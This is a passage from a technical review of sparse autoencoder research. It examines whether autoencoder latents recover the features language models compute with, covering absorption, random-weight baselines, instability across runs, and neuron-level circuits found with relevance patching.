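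### When theory guarantees recovery

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, work out mathematically when an autoencoder can recover both the features and their strengths. They assume that overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, and that the dictionary has at least as many latents as features. Under these assumptions, they prove that a dictionary containing exactly the true feature directions minimises the reconstruction error. But even this dictionary can give the wrong feature strengths for an activation.

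In one of their examples, the activation has two entries. Only the first feature affects the first entry, while the second and third features affect the second entry in opposite directions. If the features' strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third features mostly cancel. The autoencoder assigns them strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent.

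The same happens with the red, green and blue arrows in the first section. If red is present at 0.7, green at 0.5 and blue at 0.3, the autoencoder detects only red and measures it at 0.3 instead of 0.7.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only for extreme sparsity, where practically no activation contains more than one feature. In that case, if there are as many latents as features, no other dictionary does as well as the correct one. They do not rule out that, when features are less sparse, a different dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well, so even perfect training might find the wrong directions.

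The proofs cover autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share the same directions and have no offsets, so they do not apply directly to most current designs. But a better encoder would not help in these two examples. The activation (0.5, 0.2) could also have come from strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the activation alone does not show which combination produced it. These results do not contradict TopK's 99.9%, because Korznikov and colleagues measured whether the dictionary contained the right directions, not whether the autoencoder computed the right strengths for each activation.

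As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues propose changing the loss to give less weight to reconstruction errors in the coordinates that mix the most features. They report that this made the latents more interpretable in their experiments.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In a second test, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations, for which the true features are unknown. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

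- In the first, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
- In the second, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the third, the encoder directions keep their random values, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

If training finds the model's features and the usual scores measure this, the fully trained autoencoder should score much higher than the others. The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Sparse probing uses only the single best latent for each concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still associates the city with French.

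| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best handicapped one 0.87. The handicapped versions nearly match full training only if one picks the best version for each score. The random decoder comes close on probing but falls well behind on editing, and the version that scores best on editing does worse on probing. Guessing would give 0.5 on interpretability and probing, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.72 is larger than it looks.

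Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama-3-8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, the tests may have missed some real differences. Still, the gaps are surprisingly small, given that only the fully trained autoencoders are supposed to have found the model's features.

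One explanation is that training adds little. Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. They suggest that an autoencoder may mostly learn how to combine many nearly random directions. They also calculate that there is essentially no chance that any of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with a given feature. A decoder whose directions must stay that close to their random starting points therefore can't contain the model's features, unless some happen to lie near a starting direction.

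But the handicapped autoencoders still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can be written as

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose $\mathbf{u}$ freely. In 2,304 dimensions, a random $\mathbf{r}$ is nearly at right angles to any given feature, so $\mathbf{d}$ can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The restricted decoder can't match a feature exactly, but it can point towards it far more than chance would allow. Stricter limits of 0.90 and 0.95 leave less room for this, and they reduced the editing score only to 0.71 and 0.68.

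The other explanation is that the scores don't measure what training adds. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shows this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained autoencoder, so that every latent writes some other latent's direction. The autoencoder's probing and interpretability scores did not change, but its editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The autoencoder with a random decoder has a trained encoder, so it should be expected to do well on the two scores that don't depend on the decoder.

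In the same audit, an autoencoder with entirely random weights, and with thresholds set to give the usual number of active latents, scored lower than the trained one on three tests: 0.74 compared with 0.86 on probing with five latents, 0.69 compared with 0.79 on interpretability, and 0.29 compared with 0.70 on editing. The tests can therefore distinguish some training from none, but random directions already score high on probing and interpretability. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a related problem when the language model itself has random weights.

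Artificial data shows how much these tests can miss. The audit trained 35 autoencoders on the *SynthSAEBench* features and tested them on probing tasks based on single features. With 16 latents per task, almost all the autoencoders were more than 99% accurate, although the average similarity between their directions and the matching true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. Another standard test measures how well latents can remove an unwanted correlation from a classifier. A dictionary containing the exact true features scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

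Insensitive scores therefore explain the evidence better than useless training does. Fully trained autoencoders reconstruct much better than those with a random encoder or decoder, and a more demanding editing test, described below, separates trained decoders from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three handicapped versions alongside it. But if partly random autoencoders can get similar scores, good scores on these tests are only weak evidence for premise 3.

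### Latents that match a rule but do nothing

Artificial languages provide another kind of known answer, because researchers write the rules. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small two-layer transformers on three such languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. More than 99% of what the models generated followed the rules. The researchers then trained autoencoders on the output of the first layer.

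In the arithmetic language, operators come before the expressions they apply to. For example, after a two-argument operator and a single digit, exactly one more expression is needed. To write valid sequences, a model has to track how many expressions are still needed. The autoencoder learned a latent that was active exactly when that number was one, which looks like part of the model's counter.

Menon and colleagues tested the latent by fixing it at zero, at its largest value or at the negative of that value while the model completed a sequence. A high value should have made the model stop after one more expression, but in the examples they report, the model added the correct number of expressions (4, 1, 2 and 8) at every setting. In the English fragment, fixing a latent that was active only on adjectives did not visibly change the proportion of adjectives or any other part of speech, or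 whether the sentences were grammatical.

The model kept completing the expressions correctly, so it must have got the count from somewhere. Other latents may carry the same information, in which case changing one isn't enough. Or the latent may pick up a by-product of the count that the second layer doesn't use. Either way, a label based on when the latent is active would have misdescribed what it does. Interventions on the Dallas and Texas latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that this isn't true of all latents, so researchers have to test each one they want to use in a circuit.

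The autoencoders were also very sensitive to how Menon and colleagues trained them. On the arithmetic language, the model produced valid expressions 99.9% of the time when it ran on reconstructions from TopK autoencoders that left the activations at their original scale. When the researchers normalised both the inputs and the reconstructions, this fell to zero. With an L1 penalty, no setting averaged above 33% on any of the three languages. The best settings for one language weren't always the best for another.

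Menon and colleagues conclude that training should reward latents for affecting the model. They tried an extra loss term that uses the similarity between tokens in the same sequence as weak supervision. In preliminary tests, this term often produced interpretable latents that could change the model's output.

### Comparison with a dictionary built from the answer

For a real language model, the best available source of known features is a task whose circuit researchers have already traced by hand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task depends on three facts about a sentence: which name is the right answer, which name occurs twice, and which of the two names comes first.

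With these facts, one can build a dictionary without an autoencoder. The direction for "the right answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is so, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation is then approximately

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\bar{\mathbf{x}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{answer}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{repeated}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the overall average and each $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction for that sentence's value of one fact. This supervised dictionary preserved the model's behaviour and allowed precise edits, so it shows how well a sparse dictionary can do on the task.

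Makelov and colleagues compared autoencoders with it in two main ways. In one test, they replaced the activations in parts of the circuit with the autoencoders' reconstructions. In the other, they removed the reconstructed part and left only the error. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty did well on both tests if trained on sentences from the task, but poorly if trained on ordinary web text.

The second comparison tested how well the latents could be used to control the model. To change "Mary" to another name inside the model, the researchers removed one latent from an activation and added another. The edit counted as correct if the model then made the same prediction as it did with the real activation from a sentence containing the other name. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an edit that overwrote the whole activation would trivially succeed.

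Autoencoders with an L1 penalty gave much worse edits than the supervised dictionary, even when their training data came from the task. Gated and especially TopK autoencoders came close to it, most of all when the researchers chose whichever latents gave the best edit. The results were worse when they chose the latents whose activity best matched the relevant fact. As a control, they froze an autoencoder's decoder at its random starting values, which made the edits significantly worse. This is the best evidence in these experiments that training finds directions the model uses, because the test involves a known circuit and depends on the decoder.

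The newer designs succeeded because conditions were favourable. The training sentences all followed a few templates, and the TopK autoencoders had exactly three active latents, matching the three facts. Makelov and colleagues also tried a different task on a small model trained on children's stories, using TopK autoencoders trained on the model's general training text. Changing up to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised directions. Researchers who build circuits usually rely on dictionaries trained on general text, so this result is more relevant to them than the near-perfect edits.

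Even with training data from the task, the autoencoders had trouble with weaker features. One attention head uses both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either from its input changes the difference between the names' logits by about 0.5. With the best settings, the autoencoders had a reasonably accurate latent for 85% of names as the correct answer but for only 10% as the repeated name. The directions for the correct answer are slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues artificially weakened them, the autoencoders found more of the repeated names. This means weak features can be missed for much the same reason as rare ones.

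The autoencoders also typically used ten or more latents to represent the order of the names, although only two orders are possible. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. In a toy version of the problem, Makelov and colleagues showed that a dictionary with many such latents can have a lower loss than one with just the two correct directions, even with unlimited training data, so more data would not prevent the autoencoders from splitting the order across many latents.

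## Whether the learned features are the units the model computes with

Premise 4 is that the model computes with the directions an autoencoder finds. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) examines a strict version of this idea, in which each feature is a direction with its own function in the model.

### Patterns in the data

The main argument against premise 4 is that latents may reflect patterns in the data instead of the model's own variables. This argument is easiest to follow for a model that processes images.

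1. The world contains a huge number of specific things, and each appears rarely. Most pictures contain no juniper bush, for example.
2. A network with limited capacity does better to summarise these things with a few general variables, such as how treelike an object is and how large it is.
3. These variables are not sparse. Every object has some size, and a treelike object can have any size.
4. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few latents per activation. Suppose bushes sit at (0.5, 0.2), houses at (0, 1) and firs at (1, 1), where the first number is treelikeness and the second is size. Latents for the two variables would both be active on bushes and firs. With one latent for each kind of object, only one is ever active.
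5. The dictionary therefore contains latents for bushes, houses and firs, while later layers use only treelikeness and size.

Someone who labelled the bush latent would be right about when it activates but wrong about how the model works. A wider dictionary could add latents for particular kinds of bush, which would make the model seem to store even more concepts.

Step 3 is less convincing for language models. Their text covers many subjects, but any one passage involves only a few. Variables for Latin grammar are inactive while the model processes computer code, even if all of them are active when it processes Latin. The autoencoder also has to divide its latents among all these subjects, so it may not have a thousand available for animals if fifty general variables would be enough.

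Step 5 is also open to doubt. Information about whether a sentence is about a bush helps to predict the next word, so training favors language models that represent bushes. The pattern in the data may therefore be the same as the variable in the model.

These replies show only that latents could match the model's variables. The variables may still be dense within one subject, and a very wide dictionary has enough latents to represent specific cases separately instead of the variables themselves.

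### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so any interpretable latents found in it must come from the text or the architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the explanations to judge whether marked tokens in new examples had activated the latent.

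In many cases, especially in the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for random transformers as for trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that two occurrences of "dog" had unrelated vectors.

Some simple algebra shows how a random network can produce such latents. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions and a layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, then

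$$W\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i=\sum_i z_i\,(W\mathbf{d}_i).$$

A linear layer turns a sparse sum of directions into another sparse sum with the same strengths and new directions. Text is already sparse, because any given word is missing from most sentences, and a random network can pass this sparsity on without computing anything useful. Real layers also have nonlinearities, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random MLPs can preserve or even increase the sparsity.

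Latents from random transformers mostly responded to one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "tasks", at every depth, while latents from the deeper layers of trained transformers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores cannot show whether autoencoders capture what a transformer learned in training.

Trained and random models differ more clearly when the autoencoder's training is repeated. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders from different random starts on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run on the real GPT-2, but few did on the random copy, although many latents there still had high-scoring explanations. Training a transformer therefore adds structure that autoencoders find reliably, but later layers might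 not use all of it.

### What later layers read

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which describe how activations vary, from features of the model, which its computations use. One of their examples is an MLP block that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons:

$$x^2\approx\sum_{i=1}^{10}w_i\,\text{ReLU}(a_i x+b_i).$$

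The next layer receives only this weighted sum, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron values matters. But the neuron values also vary in other directions as $x$ changes, and an autoencoder has to reconstruct that variation too. The output weights $w_i$ determine which direction matters, so the activations alone are not enough to identify it. A real layer might perform thousands of such calculations with overlapping sets of neurons. An autoencoder trained on that layer could then have latents that look related to the right tasks but interact with the next layer in ways that make little sense.

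In another example, a model represents colour and shape separately, and its data consist of red and blue squares and circles. A dictionary with four latents could use one each for red, blue, square and circle, with two active per object. It could also use one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active per object. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, even if later layers use colour and shape independently.

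Interventions can help settle such questions. Menon and colleagues showed that changing a latent that seemed to count expressions had no effect on the model's output. But a successful intervention shows only that the latent contains something the model uses, not that it is a separate unit in the model's computation, because a direction close to the right one has many of the same effects. Moving an activation by 1 along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a feature changes the activation's component along the feature by 0.8. Similarly, switching off a "red square" latent affects everything that depends on red.

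*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* goes further and argues that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. In the $x^2$ example, the one direction the next layer uses accounts for only part of each activation, so any dictionary that reconstructs the whole activation must also contain directions that layer ignores.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when one latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in which one latent responds to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". Together they cover the same tokens as a single "starts with L" latent. Splitting makes a circuit larger, but a reader can still recognise the related latents and group them.

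Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one feature implies another, as being a dog implies being an animal. On some inputs, the specific feature's latent replaces the general feature's latent, which it can do because its decoder direction includes the general feature's direction.

Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the direction for "animal" and $\mathbf{d}$ the direction for "dog", both of length one and at right angles. An animal that is not a dog gives the activation $\mathbf{a}$, ignoring its own species, and a dog gives $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$. Two dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

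| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the "animal" latent | $\mathbf{a}$ | $\mathbf{a}$ |
| Decoder direction of the "dog" latent | $\mathbf{d}$ | $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d})/\sqrt2$ |
| Strengths on another animal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on a dog | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| L1 norm on a dog | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption lowers the L1 norm on every dog by 0.59 without adding any error. If training penalises the number of active latents instead, absorption lowers that number by one. The encoder can easily produce this pattern, because an "animal" latent with encoder row $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{d}$ has a pre-activation of 0 on a dog and 1 on another animal.

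Training can also reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues proved that the loss keeps falling as the "dog" latent takes over a growing share $\delta$ of the animal direction. With decoder directions of length one, the L1 norm on a dog is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.62 at $\delta=0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta=1$.

A test with four artificial features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions confirmed that absorption occurs. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only together with another (the general one), absorption appeared between those two and the other two were unaffected. If the strength of the general feature varied, its latent sometimes stayed weakly active when the specific feature was present. In one example with both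 features at strength 1, the general latent had a strength of only 0.22.

The same thing happens in language models. In the third layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that responds to most tokens starting with "s" but not to "short", which activates a separate latent for that word. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. Ablating it had almost no effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, so that component was responsible for the drop.

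Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their count probably misses many cases, because it includes only those where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent dominates.

### What absorption does to a circuit

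Suppose a later latent detects things that need feeding, and its encoder row is the animal direction $\mathbf{a}$. For an animal other than a dog, the "animal" latent contributes 1 to the later latent. For a dog, the "animal" latent has strength zero, so it drops out of the graph with all its edges, and the "dog" latent contributes $1.41\times0.71=1$ instead.

The total is right in both cases, so the circuit can be perfectly faithful. But the graph for the dog shows an edge from "dog" to "needs feeding", as if the model had learned this fact about dogs in particular. Ablating the "animal" latent on sentences about dogs would change nothing, which would seem to confirm this. If this happened for 50 species, a circuit covering all of them would need 50 edges for a rule that the model applies through one direction.

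### Too few latents, or the wrong number active

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes a different error, called hedging. If a dictionary has too few latents for features that tend to occur together, its latents mix those features. Suppose a fifth of animals are dogs, and the dictionary has an "animal" latent but none for dogs. If the latent has strength 1 on every animal, the decoder vector with the smallest squared error is the average activation, $\mathbf{a}+0.2\,\mathbf{d}$. Its average squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the correct vector $\mathbf{a}$.

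The "animal" latent adds a little "dog" to the reconstruction of every cat. A circuit for a sentence about cats would therefore have a false edge from "animal" to any later latent that detects dogs, and an error node would have to cancel its effect. This calculation does not involve the sparsity penalty, so lowering the penalty would not solve the problem.

Setting L0 too low also mixes features. If $k$ is 1 and the latents for "animal" and "dog" are separate, a TopK autoencoder can use only one of them on a dog, which leaves a squared error of 1. Merging the two latents removes this error, so the reconstruction error alone favours the merged latent.

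In the first-letter tests on Gemma Scope, latents from dictionaries with a low L0 were usually right when active but missed many tokens. Latents from dictionaries with a high L0 missed fewer tokens but were active on many wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results also varied by letter.

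### Latents that disappear when the wording changes

If a latent represents a meaning that the model uses, it should usually stay active when someone rephrases the text. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, from September 2026, measures a latent's sensitivity, which is the probability that it remains active on a paraphrase of a text that activated it. As mentioned earlier, sensitivity fell in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 when $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the highest setting. For rare latents, it fell from 64.5% to 49.7%.

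The cause seems to be that many pre-activations are close to the cutoff. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the three highest pre-activations are 3.00, 1.21 and 1.20. A tiny change in wording can swap the second and third latents, although the activation has hardly changed. The gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was below 0.01 for 10% of examples with $k=32$ and for 54% with $k=128$. When latents were grouped by how far they were above the cutoff, 94.1% of the closest group dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the farthest.

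A circuit found from one wording may therefore lack nodes that appear with another, even if the model does the same thing with both. Some latents should drop out, because they represent details of wording that a paraphrase is meant to change. However, the test counts latents as rare only if they are active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, and it excludes rarer ones. With 12,288 latents and $k=32$, the average latent is active on less than 0.3%.

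As a remedy, the same study tested an extra loss term that trains the latents active on a text to stay ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points, and reconstruction stayed about as good as before.

### Different starting points, different latents

If an autoencoder recovered the units a model computes with, a second training run should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Like Ghosh and colleagues, they counted a latent as shared only if both its encoder and decoder directions matched. Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of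 Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single dictionary can evidently miss features that another would find.

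Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser criterion, requiring only a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the seventh layer of GPT-2 and also compared several designs. In the table, a latent is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
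|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 penalty gives the most stable latents but the worst reconstructions. Earlier studies, including that of Braun and colleagues, used smaller dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which helps explain why they found that more than 90% of latents reappeared in GPT-2. Longer training makes latents more stable up to a point, but in the main TopK setting about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

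Unstable latents matter less to the model's predictions than stable ones. Because unstable latents are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them, and this still harmed the predictions much less. The strongest nodes in a circuit are therefore probably more reproducible than the average latent, although the experiment did not test circuits. Automatic explanations of unstable latents also mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as explanations of stable ones.

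Much of the disagreement between runs may arise because axes at different angles can describe the same plane equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs covered similar regions of activation space, even though the individual directions differed. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs nearly always recovered the other 80, but a latent for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that shared planes can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in real models.

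### Wider dictionaries

A dictionary's latents also depend on its width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by adding latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one. Latents that added new information improved the reconstruction, while those that duplicated information already in the narrower dictionary made it worse unless the researchers removed the narrower dictionary's version.

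When two sparse autoencoder dictionaries for GPT-2 were compared, the smaller one had missed some features altogether. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had half as many latents. One of those 657 responded to "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was particularly inaccurate on text where that latent was active.

To test whether latents can be broken into smaller features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four directions from a new set of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E", among others. Given the explanations of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73%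 of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The new directions also resembled latents from dictionaries with fewer latents.

The breakdown is only partial, since the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest may include something specific to Einstein. The breakdown also doesn't show which description the model uses. Later layers might respond to Einstein as a single feature, to "scientist" and "German" separately, or to both. But it does show that a wider dictionary is not simply a more complete list of the same units, so two circuits built from dictionaries of different widths may have different parts.

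### Attempts to make the latents more reliable

Changing the width or L0 did not eliminate absorption in any of the dictionaries Chanin and colleagues tested. Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce absorption, but their first block of latents is a narrow dictionary, which makes it susceptible to hedging.

To reduce the differences between runs, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, scored about as well on SAEBench and had far fewer unstable latents. But this method multiplies the compute needed for training, and it selects directions for their reproducibility, whether or not the model uses them.

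Chughtai and Bushnaq think that researchers need to account for more of the model's computation when they choose the directions. Transcoders and end-to-end training do this to some extent, but Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that current versions can handle all their examples. They wrote the post at Apollo Research, which was trying to break down the model's weights directly instead.

### Whether useful units have to be unique

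Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful" way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, a circuit made of latents can be informative as long as it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the model, even if another dictionary would give a different circuit. This position drops the strict form of premise 4 but is compatible with premise 5.

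A reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post defended autoencoders by arguing that if the model represents "red" and "square" separately but the dictionary has a latent for red squares, researchers still learn that both concepts are present. The reader added that researchers can recover the effect of "red" by adding up the effects of the "red square" and "red circle" latents.

The post replied that the same defence applies to the model's own neurons. Neuron values describe an activation with no reconstruction error, and every feature can be recovered from the right combination of them. The whole purpose of a dictionary is to find those combinations, so a method that leaves this step to the researcher fails at that purpose. The reader answered that latents are still useful because it is much harder to tell from neurons which concepts the model represents.

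## Finding circuits without training a dictionary

The argument for sparse autoencoders assumes that a model's native units make poor circuits. If that is wrong, training a dictionary may be unnecessary. The main quantitative evidence for this assumption was a comparison on subject–verb agreement by Marks and colleagues, but it did not include MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found circuits about as small and faithful as those made of latents.

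### Neurons before the output projection

Llama's MLP blocks are gated, like those of most recent language models. Each neuron takes two dot products with the block's input, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and combines them:

$$a_i=\text{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i,\qquad \text{SiLU}(g)=g\,\sigma(g),\qquad \sigma(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} .$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Since $u_i$ can have either sign, a neuron's value can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and researchers often treat the two signs as separate units. A second matrix turns the layer's 14,336 neuron values into the 4,096 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream.

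This last step spreads each neuron's effect over nearly all 4,096 coordinates. If one neuron encoded that the subject is plural, a circuit of neurons would need one node for it, but a circuit of output coordinates might need hundreds or thousands.

Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to score neurons and MLP output coordinates on the same four sentence types, then kept the highest-scoring units and ablated the rest. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than the output-coordinate circuits. They think this is because neurons, unlike output coordinates, are a privileged basis. The neurons' scores also had more extreme values, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total effect.

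The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of latents from the public Llama Scope autoencoders, but a better attribution method eliminated the difference.

### Attribution with RelP

The method is called relevance patching, or RelP. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, proposed it under that name, and Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time. It estimates the effect of a node $a$ with nearly the same formula as attribution patching:

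$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{RelP}}(a)=\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{linearised}}\!\!(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}}).$$

The model processes the input normally. For the backward pass, the software treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants, fixed at their values on that input, so the resulting gradient differs from the ordinary one.

| Operation | What it computes | How RelP treats it |
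|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides a vector by its root mean square | Holds the divisor constant |
| SiLU | $g\,\sigma(g)$ | Holds $\sigma(g)$ constant |
| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from the tokens so far | Holds the weights constant |
| Gating | Multiplies $\text{SiLU}(g)$ by $u$ | Halves the gradient |

Ordinary gradients can mislead at the minimum of SiLU, near $g=-1.28$, where the function's value is −0.28 but its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient would therefore attribute none of this value to anything that contributed to $g$. RelP holds $\sigma(-1.28)\approx0.22$ constant, so the slope is 0.22, and multiplying that slope by $g$ recovers the full value of −0.28.

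The gradient has to be halved because a gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose $g=2$ and $u=3$. With $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$ held constant, the neuron's value is $0.88\times2\times3\approx5.3$. Multiplying $g$ by its gradient gives 5.3, and so does multiplying $u$ by its gradient, so their combined credit would be 10.6. Halving both gradients brings the total back to 5.3. Without the halving, the credit would double each time a path passed through another MLP block.

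Arora and colleagues prove that, with these rules and a baseline of zero, the scores at each layer add up to the same total. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes in their experiments, while RelP needs one. The researchers used the linearised model only to choose the nodes, and tested every circuit on the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved the results only slightly for MLP-output latents and not at all for residual-stream latents, so the neurons caught up. Neurons also did well when the researchers scored single sentences against a baseline of zero instead of using contrasting pairs. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output coordinates and competitive with circuits of Gemma Scope latents. For the 2B model, using a dictionary of 65,000 latents instead of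 16,000 made no significant difference.

Separate evidence indicates that RelP gives better estimates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared its scores with the exact effects of patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better in the seven other models they tried. On Pythia-70M's autoencoder latents, it gave circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

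When Arora and colleagues used RelP to score connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks on five tasks, its average result only matched that of the best version of attribution patching. Like transcoder graphs, RelP also misses neurons that matter only by changing where a later head attends, giving them a score of zero.

### Edges between neurons

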